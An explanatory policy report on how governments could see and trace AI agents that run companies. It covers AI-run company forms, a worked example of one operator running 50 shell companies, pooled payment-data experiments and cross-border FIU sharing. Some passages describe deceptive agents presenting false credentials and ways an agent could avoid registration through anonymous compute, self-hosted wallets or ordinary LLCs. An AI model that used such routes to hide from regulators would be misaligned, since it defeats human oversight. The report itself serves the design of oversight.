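Most of the criticism concerns liability. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the form could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts. That concern is serious but separate from visibility. An official would learn more about one of these companies than about an ordinary Delaware LLC, including that an agent ran it and, from the log, what the agent had done. The main weakness for identification is that the member can be another company, and if that company were an ordinary Delaware LLC, the search for a human would stop there.

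Argentina's bill would require more human involvement than President Javier Milei's phrase "non-human corporations" suggests. The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company* reports that a human administrator would have to oversee operations and that the company would be liable for damage its AI causes. Inc. Russia adds that DAOs could register only if their token holders disclosed their identities, which may deter many of them.

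### Documented deception and forecast networks

*Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), is the fullest account of how criminals might combine AI with shell companies. It covers how states such as North Korea and Iran evade sanctions to pay for weapons programmes. Arnold, a former member of the UN panel that investigated North Korea, did the research in the second half of 2025 with funding from the US State Department.

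The documented cases involve forged identities. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, and they have used AI to write CVs, invent online personas and disguise their faces in live video interviews. In Hong Kong, criminals used an AI-generated video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send them nearly $27 million. Humans ran both operations and used AI as a tool.

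Arnold's claims about shell companies are mostly forecasts. He expects AI to take over the paperwork of forming and maintaining large networks of them, with invented people as directors, and thinks agents could later manage a network's money with little human involvement. The paper's summary describes some of this in the present tense, but the paper includes no actual case of a shell company network run by AI. It also quotes FATF's judgement that the evidence on AI in this field is "too nascent to draw conclusions".

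Investigators often discover networks through clerical mistakes. Arnold describes how errors in the registration of a ship, the *MT Koti*, led UN investigators to evasion networks they hadn't known about. If software makes fewer such mistakes, registers will become less useful to investigators even if the rules stay the same. Forged faces and documents also threaten the remote identity checks that a register like Britain's increasingly depends on. This somewhat supports Knobel's preference for meeting people in person, at least for high-risk companies.

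### A company form designed for agents

Arbel and colleagues propose using company law to make agents easier to see. Their "A-corp" is a company that humans own and AI systems run. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

The new element is a digital key, which an AI manager would hold and use to sign every contract or payment for the A-corp. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A national registry would publish the matching public key, so a supplier's computer could confirm in milliseconds that an order came from that A-corp and that the agent placing it was authorized. Anything signed with the key would bind the A-corp, which couldn't avoid the obligation by blaming one of its agents.

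Treating the A-corp as the buyer avoids the problem of how to count agents. If the furniture maker's agent made five copies of itself and all of them bought timber under one A-corp's key, the law would treat them as one buyer with one set of holdings. Each purchase would also be traceable to a person, since its signature would identify the A-corp and the registry would identify the A-corp's owners.

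The proposal relies on the same resources to discipline agents. An A-corp would own the money and computing capacity that its agents need. If it caused harm, a court could take some of its property, leaving the agents less able to pursue their goals. A capable agent that could foresee this loss would take care to avoid it, and would be wary of sharing the key with agents whose goals differed from its own. Arbel and colleagues stress that an AI need not feel fear or regret for this to work. It does need to plan far enough ahead for a later penalty to matter, so a lawsuit next year would do little to deter an agent that needs only a few hours to finish its task.

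An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could reach their other assets if, for example, the A-corp had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud. Critics of the Delaware bill would presumably object to this protection too. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as an incentive to register, and say they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

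The A-corp would record transactions much better than other conduct. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal didn't buy or sign anything, so a registry of keys would not have recorded its visit.

### Would an agent that wanted to stay unseen register?

Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require registration for agents that take significant actions in public, because they acknowledge that voluntary registration would not be enough to reveal who is behind an agent. A deceptive agent could present false credentials, and some of its trading partners would prefer anonymity too, while others would rather not ask. Under the proposed law, businesses would have to check the credentials of any agent they dealt with, and could share liability for the harm it caused if they didn't. An unregistered agent could still exist, but it would struggle to find anyone willing to sell it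 computing capacity.

That pressure would be considerable if most sellers complied, but an operator could avoid it in at least two ways. Decentralised computing markets and self-hosted wallets already let customers buy some capacity without giving a name, though the markets are probably small. The larger gap is that people buying for themselves would face no new checks. A seller who believes a customer is human has no reason to ask for an A-corp's credentials, and most of the agents in the 2025 index had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. An operator could also have an ordinary LLC place the order without mentioning the agent. The mandate would therefore work much better if ordinary companies also had to name their owners, which the United States has just stopped requiring.

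Compulsory registration could still help an authority find agents that did not register. At present, an agent's absence from a register means nothing, because registration is voluntary. If nearly every legitimate agent had a registered company, an authority would have reason to investigate a large pool of computing capacity or money that was controlled by software and had no company behind it.

Registration would help most with agents whose operators never meant to hide. If the owner of a registered A-corp died while its agent was still trading, the shares would normally pass to heirs, who might know nothing about the agent but would have the legal power to stop it. An official could use the name in the register to trace the heirs through the owner's estate. If the agent had run from a personal wallet instead, the heirs might never learn that it existed.

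## Why do records held in several countries not add up to one picture?

A cloud provider, a crypto exchange and a company register can each keep accurate records of the same agent without any government learning how much the agent holds. An invented example may help explain why.

Larkfield Ltd, a company in country A, sells automated bookkeeping to small shops in country D, and an AI agent does the work. Together, the shops pay Larkfield $9,000 a month. Larkfield spends $6,000 of this on servers in country B and converts the other $3,000 into stablecoins at an exchange in country C. The exchange sends the coins to Larkfield's self-hosted wallet, which holds $36,000 after a year, before taxes and fees.

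### What each country can see

Country A has the fullest view. Its register has the company's name and perhaps an owner, and Larkfield's bank sees $9,000 arrive each month and the same amount go to a cloud provider and an exchange. A small software firm that spends most of its income on servers and saves the rest is hardly suspicious, even if it saves in an unusual form, so the bank has nothing to report to the country's FIU.

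The provider in B has a customer that pays a modest bill on time, and no authority receives a list of such customers. The exchange in C has verified Larkfield's identity and knows the wallet address, but Larkfield is a small customer that withdraws $3,000 a month. Officials in D could at most notice some shops paying about $30 each for foreign software. On the public blockchain, the wallet is one of many addresses and holds $36,000.

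Even an official who saw all of this at once would probably move on, because a bookkeeping firm with $36,000 in savings is unremarkable.

Suppose Larkfield is one of 50 such companies through which a single operator runs copies of the same agent. The operator may have an innocent reason for using separate companies, such as keeping one agent's debts from falling on the others. Together the companies spend $300,000 a month on computing and hold $1.8 million in wallets, enough to pay for six months of computing if they lost every customer. A government might well want to know about a self-funding operation with that much in reserve. But no government knows either total, and perhaps nobody does if the operator has died.

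### Identifiers that could join the records

Four shared identifiers could connect Larkfield's records in different countries.

| Identifier | Who holds it | What it connects | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company number | The register and bank in A, the exchange in C, sometimes the cloud provider in B | The legal company and its accounts | The provider may have only a trading name and a card |
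| Cloud account number | The provider in B and Larkfield | The server bill and the provider's technical logs | The exchange has no reason to record it, and the bank may not either |
| Payment reference | Larkfield's bank and the business it pays | A bank payment and the invoice it settled | A card payment may show only the provider's name |
| Wallet address | The exchange in C and the public blockchain | A verified customer and a balance | If the coins move on, no business has to know who owns the next address |

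With luck, an official in A could trace Larkfield from one record to the next. The company number leads to the bank, and the bank statement shows payments to the provider and the exchange. The provider can use the payment reference to find the cloud account, and the exchange can supply the wallet address. The official would then know what Larkfield spends and holds.

But these identifiers all belong to Larkfield alone. The other 49 companies have their own numbers, accounts, references and wallets, so the official could finish the job and still have no reason to suspect that they exist. To find them, the official needs something the companies share, such as a beneficial owner who appears in several registers, a device that signs in to several cloud accounts, or an address that several of the wallets pay into. If all 50 companies rent from the same provider, its sign-in logs may hold the best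 clue, but the provider has little reason to compare customers who pay their bills.

A common code for companies would help with part of this. *Project Aurora* (2023), a study by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub of how banks could pool payment data, describes the legal entity identifier (LEI) as the only global standard for identifying companies. An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies the same company in every country, and its public entry includes information about the company's ownership. The study recommends including it in payment messages. But LEIs are mainly for firms that trade in financial markets, so a company like Larkfield may well not have one. In 2023, work on linking the codes to beneficial owners was only beginning.

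Zawya's *CBUAE achieves a new milestone in financial innovation through Aperta* reports that a BIS project securely shared verified company details among financial networks in a cross-border trial covering five economies. The aim was to help small businesses open accounts and trade abroad more quickly. Matching records is much easier in this case because the business wants the other side to recognise it.

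### Matching errors

Without a common code, an analyst has to match names and addresses. The company might be "Larkfield Ltd" in the register and "Larkfield Books" at the cloud provider, and a director might pay the bill with a personal card. A strict matching rule would treat these as different customers. Suppose joining one company's records takes three links, and the analyst finds each link 90% of the time. The analyst would then find all three for about 73% of companies, or 36 of the 50, and would put the wallets at $1.3 million instead of $1.8 million.

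A looser rule can instead link unrelated parties. If the analyst assumes that companies with the same registered address belong together, they could link Larkfield to thousands of unrelated companies registered at the same company-formation office. The same error can occur with blockchain records, because an exchange may pay many customers from one address. These errors can hurt people who have nothing to do with the operation, for example if an authority freezes the wrong firm's account.

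An analyst who gets figures from different countries could also easily count the same money twice. The exchange's records show that Larkfield withdrew $36,000 over the year, and the blockchain shows the same $36,000 in the wallet.

More data doesn't necessarily fix these problems. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) describes how, even within one country, the American payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what the data mean. Privacy law is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it used to be. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) surveys methods that let organisations match their data without showing each other everything they hold. With such a method, the provider in B and the exchange in C could find out which customers they share. The simplest versions need identifiers to match exactly, so "Larkfield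 Ltd" and "Larkfield Books" would still look like two customers.

### The arithmetic of requests

Suppose a shop in D complains about Larkfield, and an official there sends requests to A for the bank records, B for the cloud records and C for the exchange's file. Assume each request takes 30 days and succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to publish good figures on how often such requests succeed.

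All three requests succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. For that to reach 80%, each request would have to succeed about 93% of the time.

The three requests take 90 days if the official sends them one after another and 30 days if they go out together, but sending them together requires knowing whom to ask. The official in D starts with only the name of a company in A, and learns which provider and exchange the company uses only when the bank records arrive. The requests to B and C can then go out together, for a total of 60 days. In the 20% of cases where the first request fails, the official learns nothing. If the official knew all three addressees from the start, the chance of learning nothing would be less than 1%.

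The result also depends on the assumption that the requests succeed or fail independently. El Khoury lists staff shortages and old computer systems among the obstacles to cross-border investigations. If requests fail for those reasons, one failure barely changes the chance of another. But if they fail because the official can't identify a crime, all three will probably fail together. In the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together, the official gets everything 80% of the time and nothing the other 20%.

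Thirty days is also optimistic, since mutual legal assistance takes ten months on average. Even in 90 days, the 50 companies would spend another $900,000 on computing and add $450,000 to their wallets.

The hardest step for the official would be getting a list of all 50 companies. With that list, the official could send 150 requests and would get complete records for about 26 of the companies. That would probably be enough, because finding a dozen companies with the same owner would already show that there was one operation.

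### Experiments with pooled payment data

Pooling records in advance might produce such a list, because software could look for connections before anyone had a suspect. The best experimental evidence comes from research on detecting money laundering. For Project Aurora, the BIS Innovation Hub generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses, which used 29 financial institutions in six countries. It hid laundering schemes in the data. In a typical scheme, money spread out from one account through layers of others, often across borders, and came back together at the end.

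The researchers then looked for the launderers from the viewpoint of a single institution, a whole country and all six countries. They compared fixed rules, which many banks use to flag payments, with several kinds of machine learning. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as the accounts themselves, performed best. They also tested ways to pool the data while protecting customers' privacy.

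| Who sees what | Share of launderers found | False positives, compared with fixed rules at one institution |
|---|---|---|
| One institution, fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| One institution, machine learning | More than twice as many as with rules | About 40% fewer |
| National pool, with privacy protection | About 60% | Similar to the cross-border pool |
| National pools that train a model together | About 70% | Over 75% fewer |
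| Cross-border pool, with privacy protection | About 75% | About 80% fewer |
| Cross-border pool, without protection | About 80% | More than 75% fewer |

The Hub's headline result is that pooling can triple detection, but this compares pooled data analysed by machine learning with unpooled data checked against fixed rules. Machine learning at a single institution had already more than doubled detection, so on these figures better software accounts for around half of the improvement and pooling for the rest. Pooling also reduced false positives, meaning innocent customers whom the system flags, and most of that reduction came from pooling at the national level. Cross-border pooling was best at revealing the shape of a whole network, which national systems could trace only as far as their own borders.

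Protecting privacy involved a modest trade-off. The researchers first tried to encrypt everything in a form that a computer can analyse without decrypting, but the encrypted data were too large to handle. Instead, they encrypted the details that identified people and added random noise to the payment data. In another arrangement, each institution kept its payment data private, trained a model on them and shared only what the model had learned. This found slightly under 70% of launderers but reduced false positives by only 40%, a reduction that a single institution could achieve alone with machine learning.

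*Project Hertha* (2025), a later experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, had more modest results. It used artificial data modelled on the United Kingdom, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over a year. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system, which has data on transfers between all the banks but much less on each customer, found 39%. When the banks could also use the payment system's risk scores, they found 49%.

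Hertha's results differ from Aurora's partly because both sides of Hertha's comparison used machine learning. Its banks were also already good at the task, and the payment system's scores gave them a partial view of the network rather than access to all the pooled data. Hertha therefore seems the better guide to what an extra source of data adds when each participant already has modern software. The gain was larger for types of scheme that the model had never seen, where detection rose from 33% to 41%.

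Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a similar test with 13 institutions and ten million artificial transactions. A model the institutions trained together was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. This comparison isolates the benefit of more data better than Aurora's headline result does, but the source is a press release with few details.

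Evidence from real payments is still scarce. Aurora's artificial data had no missing fields and used the same format everywhere. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub was still launching the project's second phase, for which it planned real-world trials. Swift also intended to use real transactions in its next round. Five banks in Singapore have reportedly begun pooling transaction data to identify scams (PYMNTS, *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud*, 2026). Their work should eventually show how well pooling works with messy records, though only within one country.

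### From laundering networks to agents

Here too, someone who sees several parts of a coordinated operation can probably notice things that no single participant can, but the detection rates don't carry over.

The most serious problem is the lack of past cases to learn from. Hertha's successful models trained on accounts that the researchers had labelled as illicit. When the researchers tried models without labels that looked for anything unusual, detection fell to 6%, and 92–95% of the flagged accounts were innocent. Nobody has a collection of confirmed cases in which an agent quietly built up holdings across several countries. Researchers could invent some, as they did for money laundering, but the invented laundering cases drew on decades of real investigations.

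It is also unclear what the model should look for. An investigator can eventually confirm whether a money-laundering alert was right, because laundering is a crime. Larkfield's operator may have done nothing illegal, so finding that one person controls all 50 companies would not settle whether the alert was right.

The timing also differs. Aurora's schemes lasted at most 14 days and moved money quickly between accounts. Larkfield's wallet grows by the same small amount every month and would have reached only $6,000 in the two months Aurora's data cover.

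Finally, the 50 companies may never pay one another. A laundering network is visible in payment data because the launderers have to move money between their accounts, and a graph neural network learns from those transfers. Larkfield and the other 49 each receive money from their own customers and pay a cloud provider that thousands of unrelated firms also pay. Even if every bank payment in all four countries were pooled, the data might show 50 separate small businesses. The links would be in ownership registers, cloud sign-in logs or later transfers between the wallets. The BIS Innovation Hub acknowledges that some kinds of financial crime can't be found from payments alone and may require corporate or tax records, but neither Aurora nor Hertha tested adding them. Hertha also left out business accounts and crypto, which together make up all of Larkfield's money.

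## How do financial intelligence units share information, and how well does it work?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) can combine bank reports with the company, tax and police records that the BIS experiments left out, and it can ask its counterparts abroad to do the same. FIUs have exchanged information this way for about 30 years, so their experience is probably the best evidence of what happens when many countries agree to tell each other about people who may have done nothing wrong.

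### From a bank's suspicion to a police file

Suppose Larkfield's bank in country A notices that the passport photo of Larkfield's director also appears in another company's file under a different name. The bank now suspects fraud, so it sends A's FIU a suspicious activity report, which banks and other regulated businesses must file when they suspect a crime. The report might not mention an AI agent, because the bank might not know that Larkfield uses one.

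A's FIU compares the report with older ones and searches the company register, tax files and any police records it can access. It can also ask the bank for more documents. Larkfield's statements show monthly transfers to an exchange in country C, so A's FIU asks its counterpart there for information. It sends the request over the Egmont Secure Web, the encrypted network of the Egmont Group, a worldwide association of FIUs.

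Under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), the request should describe the case, explain its connection with C and state the purpose of the inquiry. The group's *Informal Int Cooperation Brochure For FIUs* (2025) also warns against "fishing expeditions", so A's FIU can ask for the exchange's file on Larkfield but not for a list of every small software company that buys stablecoins.

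C's FIU should then obtain any information it could get for a case of its own. For example, it may be able to question the exchange even if the exchange has never reported Larkfield. The principles encourage it to send at least a partial answer within 30 business days, or about six weeks. Suppose the answer includes Larkfield's wallet address and shows that seven other companies opened accounts with the same telephone number. A's FIU would then know about eight of the operator's 50 companies.

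A's FIU may use this answer in its own analysis, but it needs the consent of C's FIU before giving it to the police. Under a 2022 amendment to Egmont's rules, if A's FIU named the police force in its original request, it may assume consent unless C's FIU explicitly refuses. C's FIU may refuse if, for example, disclosure could damage a criminal investigation, but it has to explain why. Without some control over later use, C's FIU would have good reason to send less.

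The police would normally treat the answer as a lead. A prosecutor who wants the exchange's records as evidence will usually still need mutual legal assistance, but can now ask for one file from one company. Meanwhile, the FIUs may be able to stop the money from moving. In a Latvian human trafficking investigation that began in 2020, quick cooperation with foreign FIUs led to a temporary freeze on money abroad before any formal legal assistance, according to FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026).

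A's FIU could also ask the FIU in country B about Larkfield's servers, but it might learn little. FATF's standards don't require cloud providers to report suspicions, so B's FIU may have no reports from them and no power to question them.

### Asking and volunteering

Two FATF standards underlie this procedure. Recommendation 29 calls for every country to have an FIU that receives and analyses suspicious activity reports, can obtain further information and decides independently what to pass on. Recommendation 40 covers cooperation between authorities outside mutual legal assistance, and calls for them to help each other quickly, both when asked and unprompted. FATF can publicly list countries with serious failings.

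The Egmont Group turns these standards into working rules. Its principles bind members, but its *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2024) is only a framework they can aspire to.

A's message to C was a request. If C's FIU had noticed the eight companies first, it could have told A's FIU without being asked. Egmont calls this a spontaneous disclosure, and the recipient doesn't have to reply. Spontaneous disclosures help with the hardest step in the Larkfield example, finding out that the other companies exist, because A's FIU can't ask about companies it has never heard of.

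An FIU also cannot simply ask every other FIU for help. Under Egmont's principles, an FIU that writes to several others at once must explain how the case is connected to each of their countries. This protects small units from floods of irrelevant questions, as well as the privacy of people whose names would otherwise circulate worldwide. But an FIU that has only a name or a wallet address, and doesn't know which country to approach, has to rely on another FIU to volunteer the answer. Egmont's members should share information spontaneously, but they largely decide for themselves what might interest another country.

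### Administrative, police and judicial FIUs

How much C's FIU can send also depends on where it sits in C's government. The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026) gives the types of the 139 FIUs that answered its survey. The effects on sharing in the right-hand column are tendencies, since national laws vary widely.

| Type | Number | Usual home | Likely effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
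| Administrative | 102 | A ministry, a central bank or a separate agency | May have to ask the police for criminal records before sharing them |
| Police | 18 | A police force | Can often search police files directly, but other officers may be close to the foreign material |
| Judicial | 2 | A prosecutor's office | Close to decisions on prosecution, but the secrecy of an open case may delay an answer |
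| Hybrid | 17 | A mixture of these | Depends on the combination |

If Larkfield's director had a criminal record in C, a police FIU might find it within minutes. Transparency International EU's *European Union legislative framework on Financial Intelligence Units (FIUs)* (2026) reports that investigators in Portugal and Lithuania consider it a major advantage that their FIUs are part of the police, because reports lead to investigations more easily. An administrative FIU puts some distance between banks and the police, which may make banks more willing to report customers on only a vague suspicion.

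Egmont's rules forbid an FIU to refuse a request just because the other unit is of a different type. If staff at other authorities can search an FIU's database, the rules also require the FIU to keep foreign information where those staff can't see it without the sender's consent. Otherwise, a whole police force might read an answer that C's FIU sent to a small analysis unit.

No rule can give an FIU a power it lacks under its own law. Of the 139 units, 97 can suspend a transaction, 58 can freeze money or other assets, and only 22 can carry out criminal investigations or prosecutions. If A's FIU asked C's to hold a payment, C's might not be able to, because 42 of the units can't suspend transactions. The Egmont Group advises its members to check whether the other unit has the power they need before they ask.

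### A closer arrangement in the European Union

The EU's FIUs have a separate network, FIU.net, which lets them search for a connection without knowing which country to ask. It compares the units' data using codes in place of names. If the coded details of Larkfield's director match an entry elsewhere, A's FIU learns that there is a "hit" and can ask that unit for the details. If nothing matches, no other unit learns the director's name. The method finds only people already in another unit's data, so it wouldn't reveal 49 companies that nobody had recorded anything about.

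The EU is also making replies faster. A 2024 directive generally gives an FIU five working days to answer another FIU, or one in urgent cases. Member states have until July 2027 to put these limits into national law. Two consecutive rounds of requests would then take about two weeks, compared with the 60 days assumed for Larkfield.

For a complicated case, several FIUs can pool their data and staff for a limited time in a joint analysis. The French and Luxembourg units did this in 2023 to investigate a VAT fraud network. According to Transparency International EU, they compared large sets of bank and tax records and mapped a web of shell companies that neither unit could have found alone. They then referred the case to the European Public Prosecutor's Office. This is the closest real example of building the kind of picture that was missing for Larkfield, although both units already knew they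 were looking for a crime.

A new EU body based in Frankfurt, the Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA), will run FIU.net and coordinate joint analyses. When an FIU proposes a joint analysis and AMLA considers it relevant, AMLA has five days to invite the other countries concerned. If at least one accepts, the work should start within 20 days of AMLA's assessment. AMLA can't force a unit to take part, but a unit that declines must give its reasons. If two units disagree about sharing information, AMLA can mediate and issue a non-binding opinion.

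Much of this is still being set up. AMLA had received its first six delegates from national FIUs by the end of 2025, though each of the 27 member states must eventually send at least one (AMLA, 2026). The transfer of FIU.net should be complete by 2027, according to PwC Legal's *Financial Services*. AMLP Forum reports that AMLA planned to coordinate its first joint analysis by the end of 2026.

AMLA's other work, on how FIUs exchange information, may matter more. National units and their banks record suspicions in different formats, which makes exchange harder. In July 2026, AMLA sent the European Commission a set of common templates for messages between FIUs, along with simpler rules on consent. Some of the requirements take effect in July 2027 and the more technical ones a year later, according to Plenitude Consulting's *AMLA Finalises FIU Cooperation and EPPO Reporting Standards* (2026).

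The same month, AMLA (2026) began consulting on common criteria for when a suspicious activity report concerns another EU country, so that the FIU receiving it should pass it on. Each FIU now follows its own practice, which AMLA says causes delays and legal uncertainty. Common criteria would make many decisions that now depend on judgement routine. The Egmont Group may take a similar approach. It is developing a matching system for its own network, and its next strategic plan could require members to exchange information more systematically, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* (2026).

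### Bringing private firms into the exchange

Banks and crypto exchanges send FIUs a great deal of information but traditionally get little back. A bank may report Larkfield's director and never learn whether its suspicion was right, or that another bank shared it. Public-private partnerships try to fix this by letting authorities and firms regularly discuss threats and sometimes named suspects. FATF counted at least 84 such partnerships. Most share general information, such as warning signs of a new fraud, because it raises fewer legal problems. Just over half of the jurisdictions in FATF's survey also share case details.

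Hong Kong's Virtual Asset Intelligence Taskforce, which began work in November 2025, is the partnership most relevant to an agent's crypto wallet. The Block lists its members as the police, customs, the monetary authority, the securities regulator and licensed crypto trading platforms. If the police know that a wallet received stolen money and a platform knows which customer sends coins there, they can combine these facts without waiting for the platform to become suspicious on its own. Raymond Chan of the monetary authority says that the task force has improved the quality of intelligence and strengthened prevention and detection. However, he represents one of its members, and the task force has had little time to produce results that an outsider could check. The licensed platforms also can't identify the owner of a self-hosted wallet that has never dealt with any of them.

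Singapore's police run an Anti-Scam Centre that works with banks, telecoms firms and online marketplaces. In October 2024 the centre started FRONTIER+, an alliance of anti-scam agencies that had grown to 13 jurisdictions by the end of 2025. Some of these agencies are partnerships with private firms, so a warning in one country can reach banks in another through the two countries' agencies. FATF reports that two joint operations in 2025 led to 2,100 arrests and the seizure of about S$28.2 million from more than 36,000 frozen bank accounts.

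That comes to less than S$800 an account, perhaps because the scammers had already moved most of the money. Blocking 36,000 accounts must still have hindered them considerably. Scam victims make this work much easier, because they complain quickly and can usually say which account they paid. The FIU investigating Larkfield would have no such help, because Larkfield's customers are getting the bookkeeping they paid for.

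Firms also need a legal gateway, a provision that lets them share otherwise confidential information, but they may not use it even when they have one. A 2017 British law lets banks exchange suspicions about money laundering, but FATF found that it had been used only six times, all in 2020 and 2021. Firms seem to find a 2023 law more useful. In one case, a bank warned another about a customer who was depositing large amounts of cash. The second bank found a network through which more than £10 million had passed, some of it legitimate, and restricted over £1 million. The authorities then obtained orders freezing £159,000.

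A gateway can be narrow and still be useful. In May 2026 the French central bank opened a register where banks and other payment firms flag account numbers they suspect are used for fraud. The register contains no names and keeps each entry for 13 months. A French bank can therefore check whether other firms have flagged a supplier's account, but it learns nothing about the supplier's other business.

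### What the numbers show

The figures below come from the Egmont Group's annual report and its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026), the EU directive, FATF's overview of partnerships, and Dolan and Bergin's review for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre, *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing* (2025).

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
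|---|---|---|
| Members of the Egmont Group | 186 in July 2026 | Says nothing about how active they are |
| Reports of suspicion | 22.6 million in 2024 | National rules on what to report differ, and not every FIU answers the survey |
| Requests between FIUs | 22,625 in 2024 | One request may concern a single person or more than 50 |
| Spontaneous disclosures | 106,736 in 2024 | Includes disclosures to foreign authorities other than FIUs |
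| Response time | At least a partial answer in 30 business days; five working days under the new EU rules | These are targets, not measurements |
| Reports of immediate value to active investigations | 10–20% | Estimates from interviews with heads of FIUs, published in 2017 |
| Money recovered | About 15% of reported scam losses in Singapore in 2025 | One country and one kind of crime |

FIUs sent each other about one request for every 1,000 reports they received. Even with every spontaneous disclosure included, they sent fewer than six cross-border messages per 1,000 reports. We should expect a low figure, because many reports concern purely domestic matters. Judging whether this one is too low would require knowing how many reports had a foreign connection that nobody pursued.

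The Anti-Scam Centre recovered more than S$140 million of the over S$900 million lost to scams. This figure is more reliable than most because victims told the police what they had lost. Money laundering has no equivalent total because launderers don't report how much they launder. Authorities know fairly well how much laundered money they recover, but any estimate of the share recovered depends on a guess at the total.

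Even figures that look good can be hard to interpret. FATF presents Austria as a success because a new working group on shell companies nearly doubled results in six months. Austria's financial police issued 181 freezing orders in the first half of 2026, compared with 117 in all of 2025. But the same passage lists confiscation orders worth €186 million for 2025 and €18.2 million for the half-year, a fall of about 90%. One of the amounts may be a misprint, or one very large case may have inflated the 2025 total. An official who wanted to copy the Austrian group couldn't tell from these figures whether it had recovered more money.

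### Too many reports, slow answers and little proof

If only 10–20% of reports help with an active investigation, FIUs spend much of their time on reports that don't. They received about 62,000 reports a day in 2024. Dolan and Bergin cite research suggesting that many firms report mainly to comply with the rules, partly because FIUs don't tell them what would be useful. In the 2017 study, 85–95% of the people leading private firms' work against financial crime disagreed that the reporting system was helping to discover and disrupt crime effectively.

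A report may become useful years later. A report on Larkfield's director might lead nowhere now but help the police in D identify him after an arrest in 2029. Old reports should also gain value as matching improves, because a new search can find them automatically. The 2017 estimate therefore seems to understate the reports' total worth, though it is difficult to say by how much, because the police often don't tell an FIU what became of its information. The new EU directive will require the police to give feedback. A drawback of keeping old reports is that they name many people whom a bank suspected wrongly.

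Slow answers are a problem mainly when money is moving. Six weeks is much faster than mutual legal assistance, but a thief can empty an account in minutes. Payment-stopping channels partly solve this by letting authorities freeze the money first, which gives analysts some time to find out whose it is. Hong Kong's police run a stop-payment service around the clock, and under the new EU directive an FIU can suspend a transaction for up to ten working days or an account for up to five. But a freeze requires a suspicion, so it doesn't help with a wallet that grows by $3,000 a month without raising one.

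FIUs' abilities also vary widely. FATF says that poorer countries often lack staff and basic technology, but Sweden also reported old systems that require manual workarounds and introduce errors. The Egmont Group responds with training, and about 9,400 people have registered on its online learning platform. Training should help an overstretched unit write better requests, but it can't give the unit access to a database its government has never built. If Larkfield's exchange is in that unit's country, excellent FIUs elsewhere won't make up for the missing database.

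There is little evidence that this sharing reduces crime. Britain's main partnership reportedly identified 10,700 suspicious accounts between 2015 and 2025 that the police hadn't known about, but Dolan and Bergin note that independent assessments of such partnerships are scarce. Nobody knows how many of those accounts the banks would have reported anyway. British officials told FATF that some firms respond to shared intelligence by dropping the customer. This reduces the firm's own risk, but the customer may then open an account at a bank that doesn't know about the suspicion.

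## What would a similar arrangement for AI agents have to contain?

Nobody seems to have published a complete design for an FIU-style exchange of information about AI agents. But many of the parts exist, either in proposals about agents or in how FIUs already work, and a government assembling them would have to make seven decisions.

| Decision | Main options | Where the options come from |
|---|---|---|
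| Who reports | Developers, operators, cloud providers, crypto service providers, payment firms | Published proposals for developers and cloud providers; the FIU model for financial firms |
| What triggers a report | Large holdings, no identifiable operator, copying to new servers, a breach of task limits | Published work for large holdings and breaches; mostly inference for the other two |
| What a report contains | An account of the event, identifiers for matching, or both | Published proposals for the account; the FIU model for the identifiers |
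| Who receives it | FIUs, government AI institutes or a new body | Published proposals for institutes and a new body; inference for FIUs |
| What may cross a border | A coded match, a summary or the full file | The FIU model |
| Legal gateway | An existing law on cyber threats, or a new provision | American law for cyber threats; inference for anything wider |
| Emergencies | A duty contact, an order to keep records, a short freeze | Published practices within companies; the FIU model between governments |

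### A trigger without a crime

American financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year. According to *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026), they must file a report when they identify transactions that involve illegal proceeds or seem designed to evade reporting rules. The transactions of an agent that earns fees honestly and saves them meet neither condition.

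In practice, suspicion is vaguer than the law suggests. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) points out that banks often monitor customers without a stable definition of suspicious behaviour and that AI monitoring can flag someone for resembling a pattern that people only partly understand. Banks could presumably extend those patterns to cover agents. But no later investigation could confirm a vague suspicion about lawful conduct, so the trigger itself has to describe something a firm can observe.

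Governments already collect some financial information about people they don't suspect of wrongdoing, as with the new tax reports on crypto customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) mentions a closer precedent. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, collects identifying details about traders above a certain size, which lets it add up one trader's positions across several accounts and brokers. Being a large trader isn't an offence, but a large trader's mistakes can hurt other people.

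### Four possible triggers

*Visibility into AI Agents* makes much the same argument about agents. It suggests that companies running agents could flag any agent that makes transactions above a certain amount, uses a lot of computing capacity, starts many sub-agents or connects to many physical systems at once. According to the paper, gaining this kind of influence may be harmless, but any failure by such an agent would do more damage. The company could pause the activity until the user explicitly approved it. Sending the flag to a government is a further step, which this report infers from what banks do.

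A trigger based on size alone would mostly catch successful businesses. It would also miss an operator with many small holdings, such as the 50 companies in the Larkfield example, unless the authority could add them together as the CFTC does. Adding them together requires knowing that they have the same owner.

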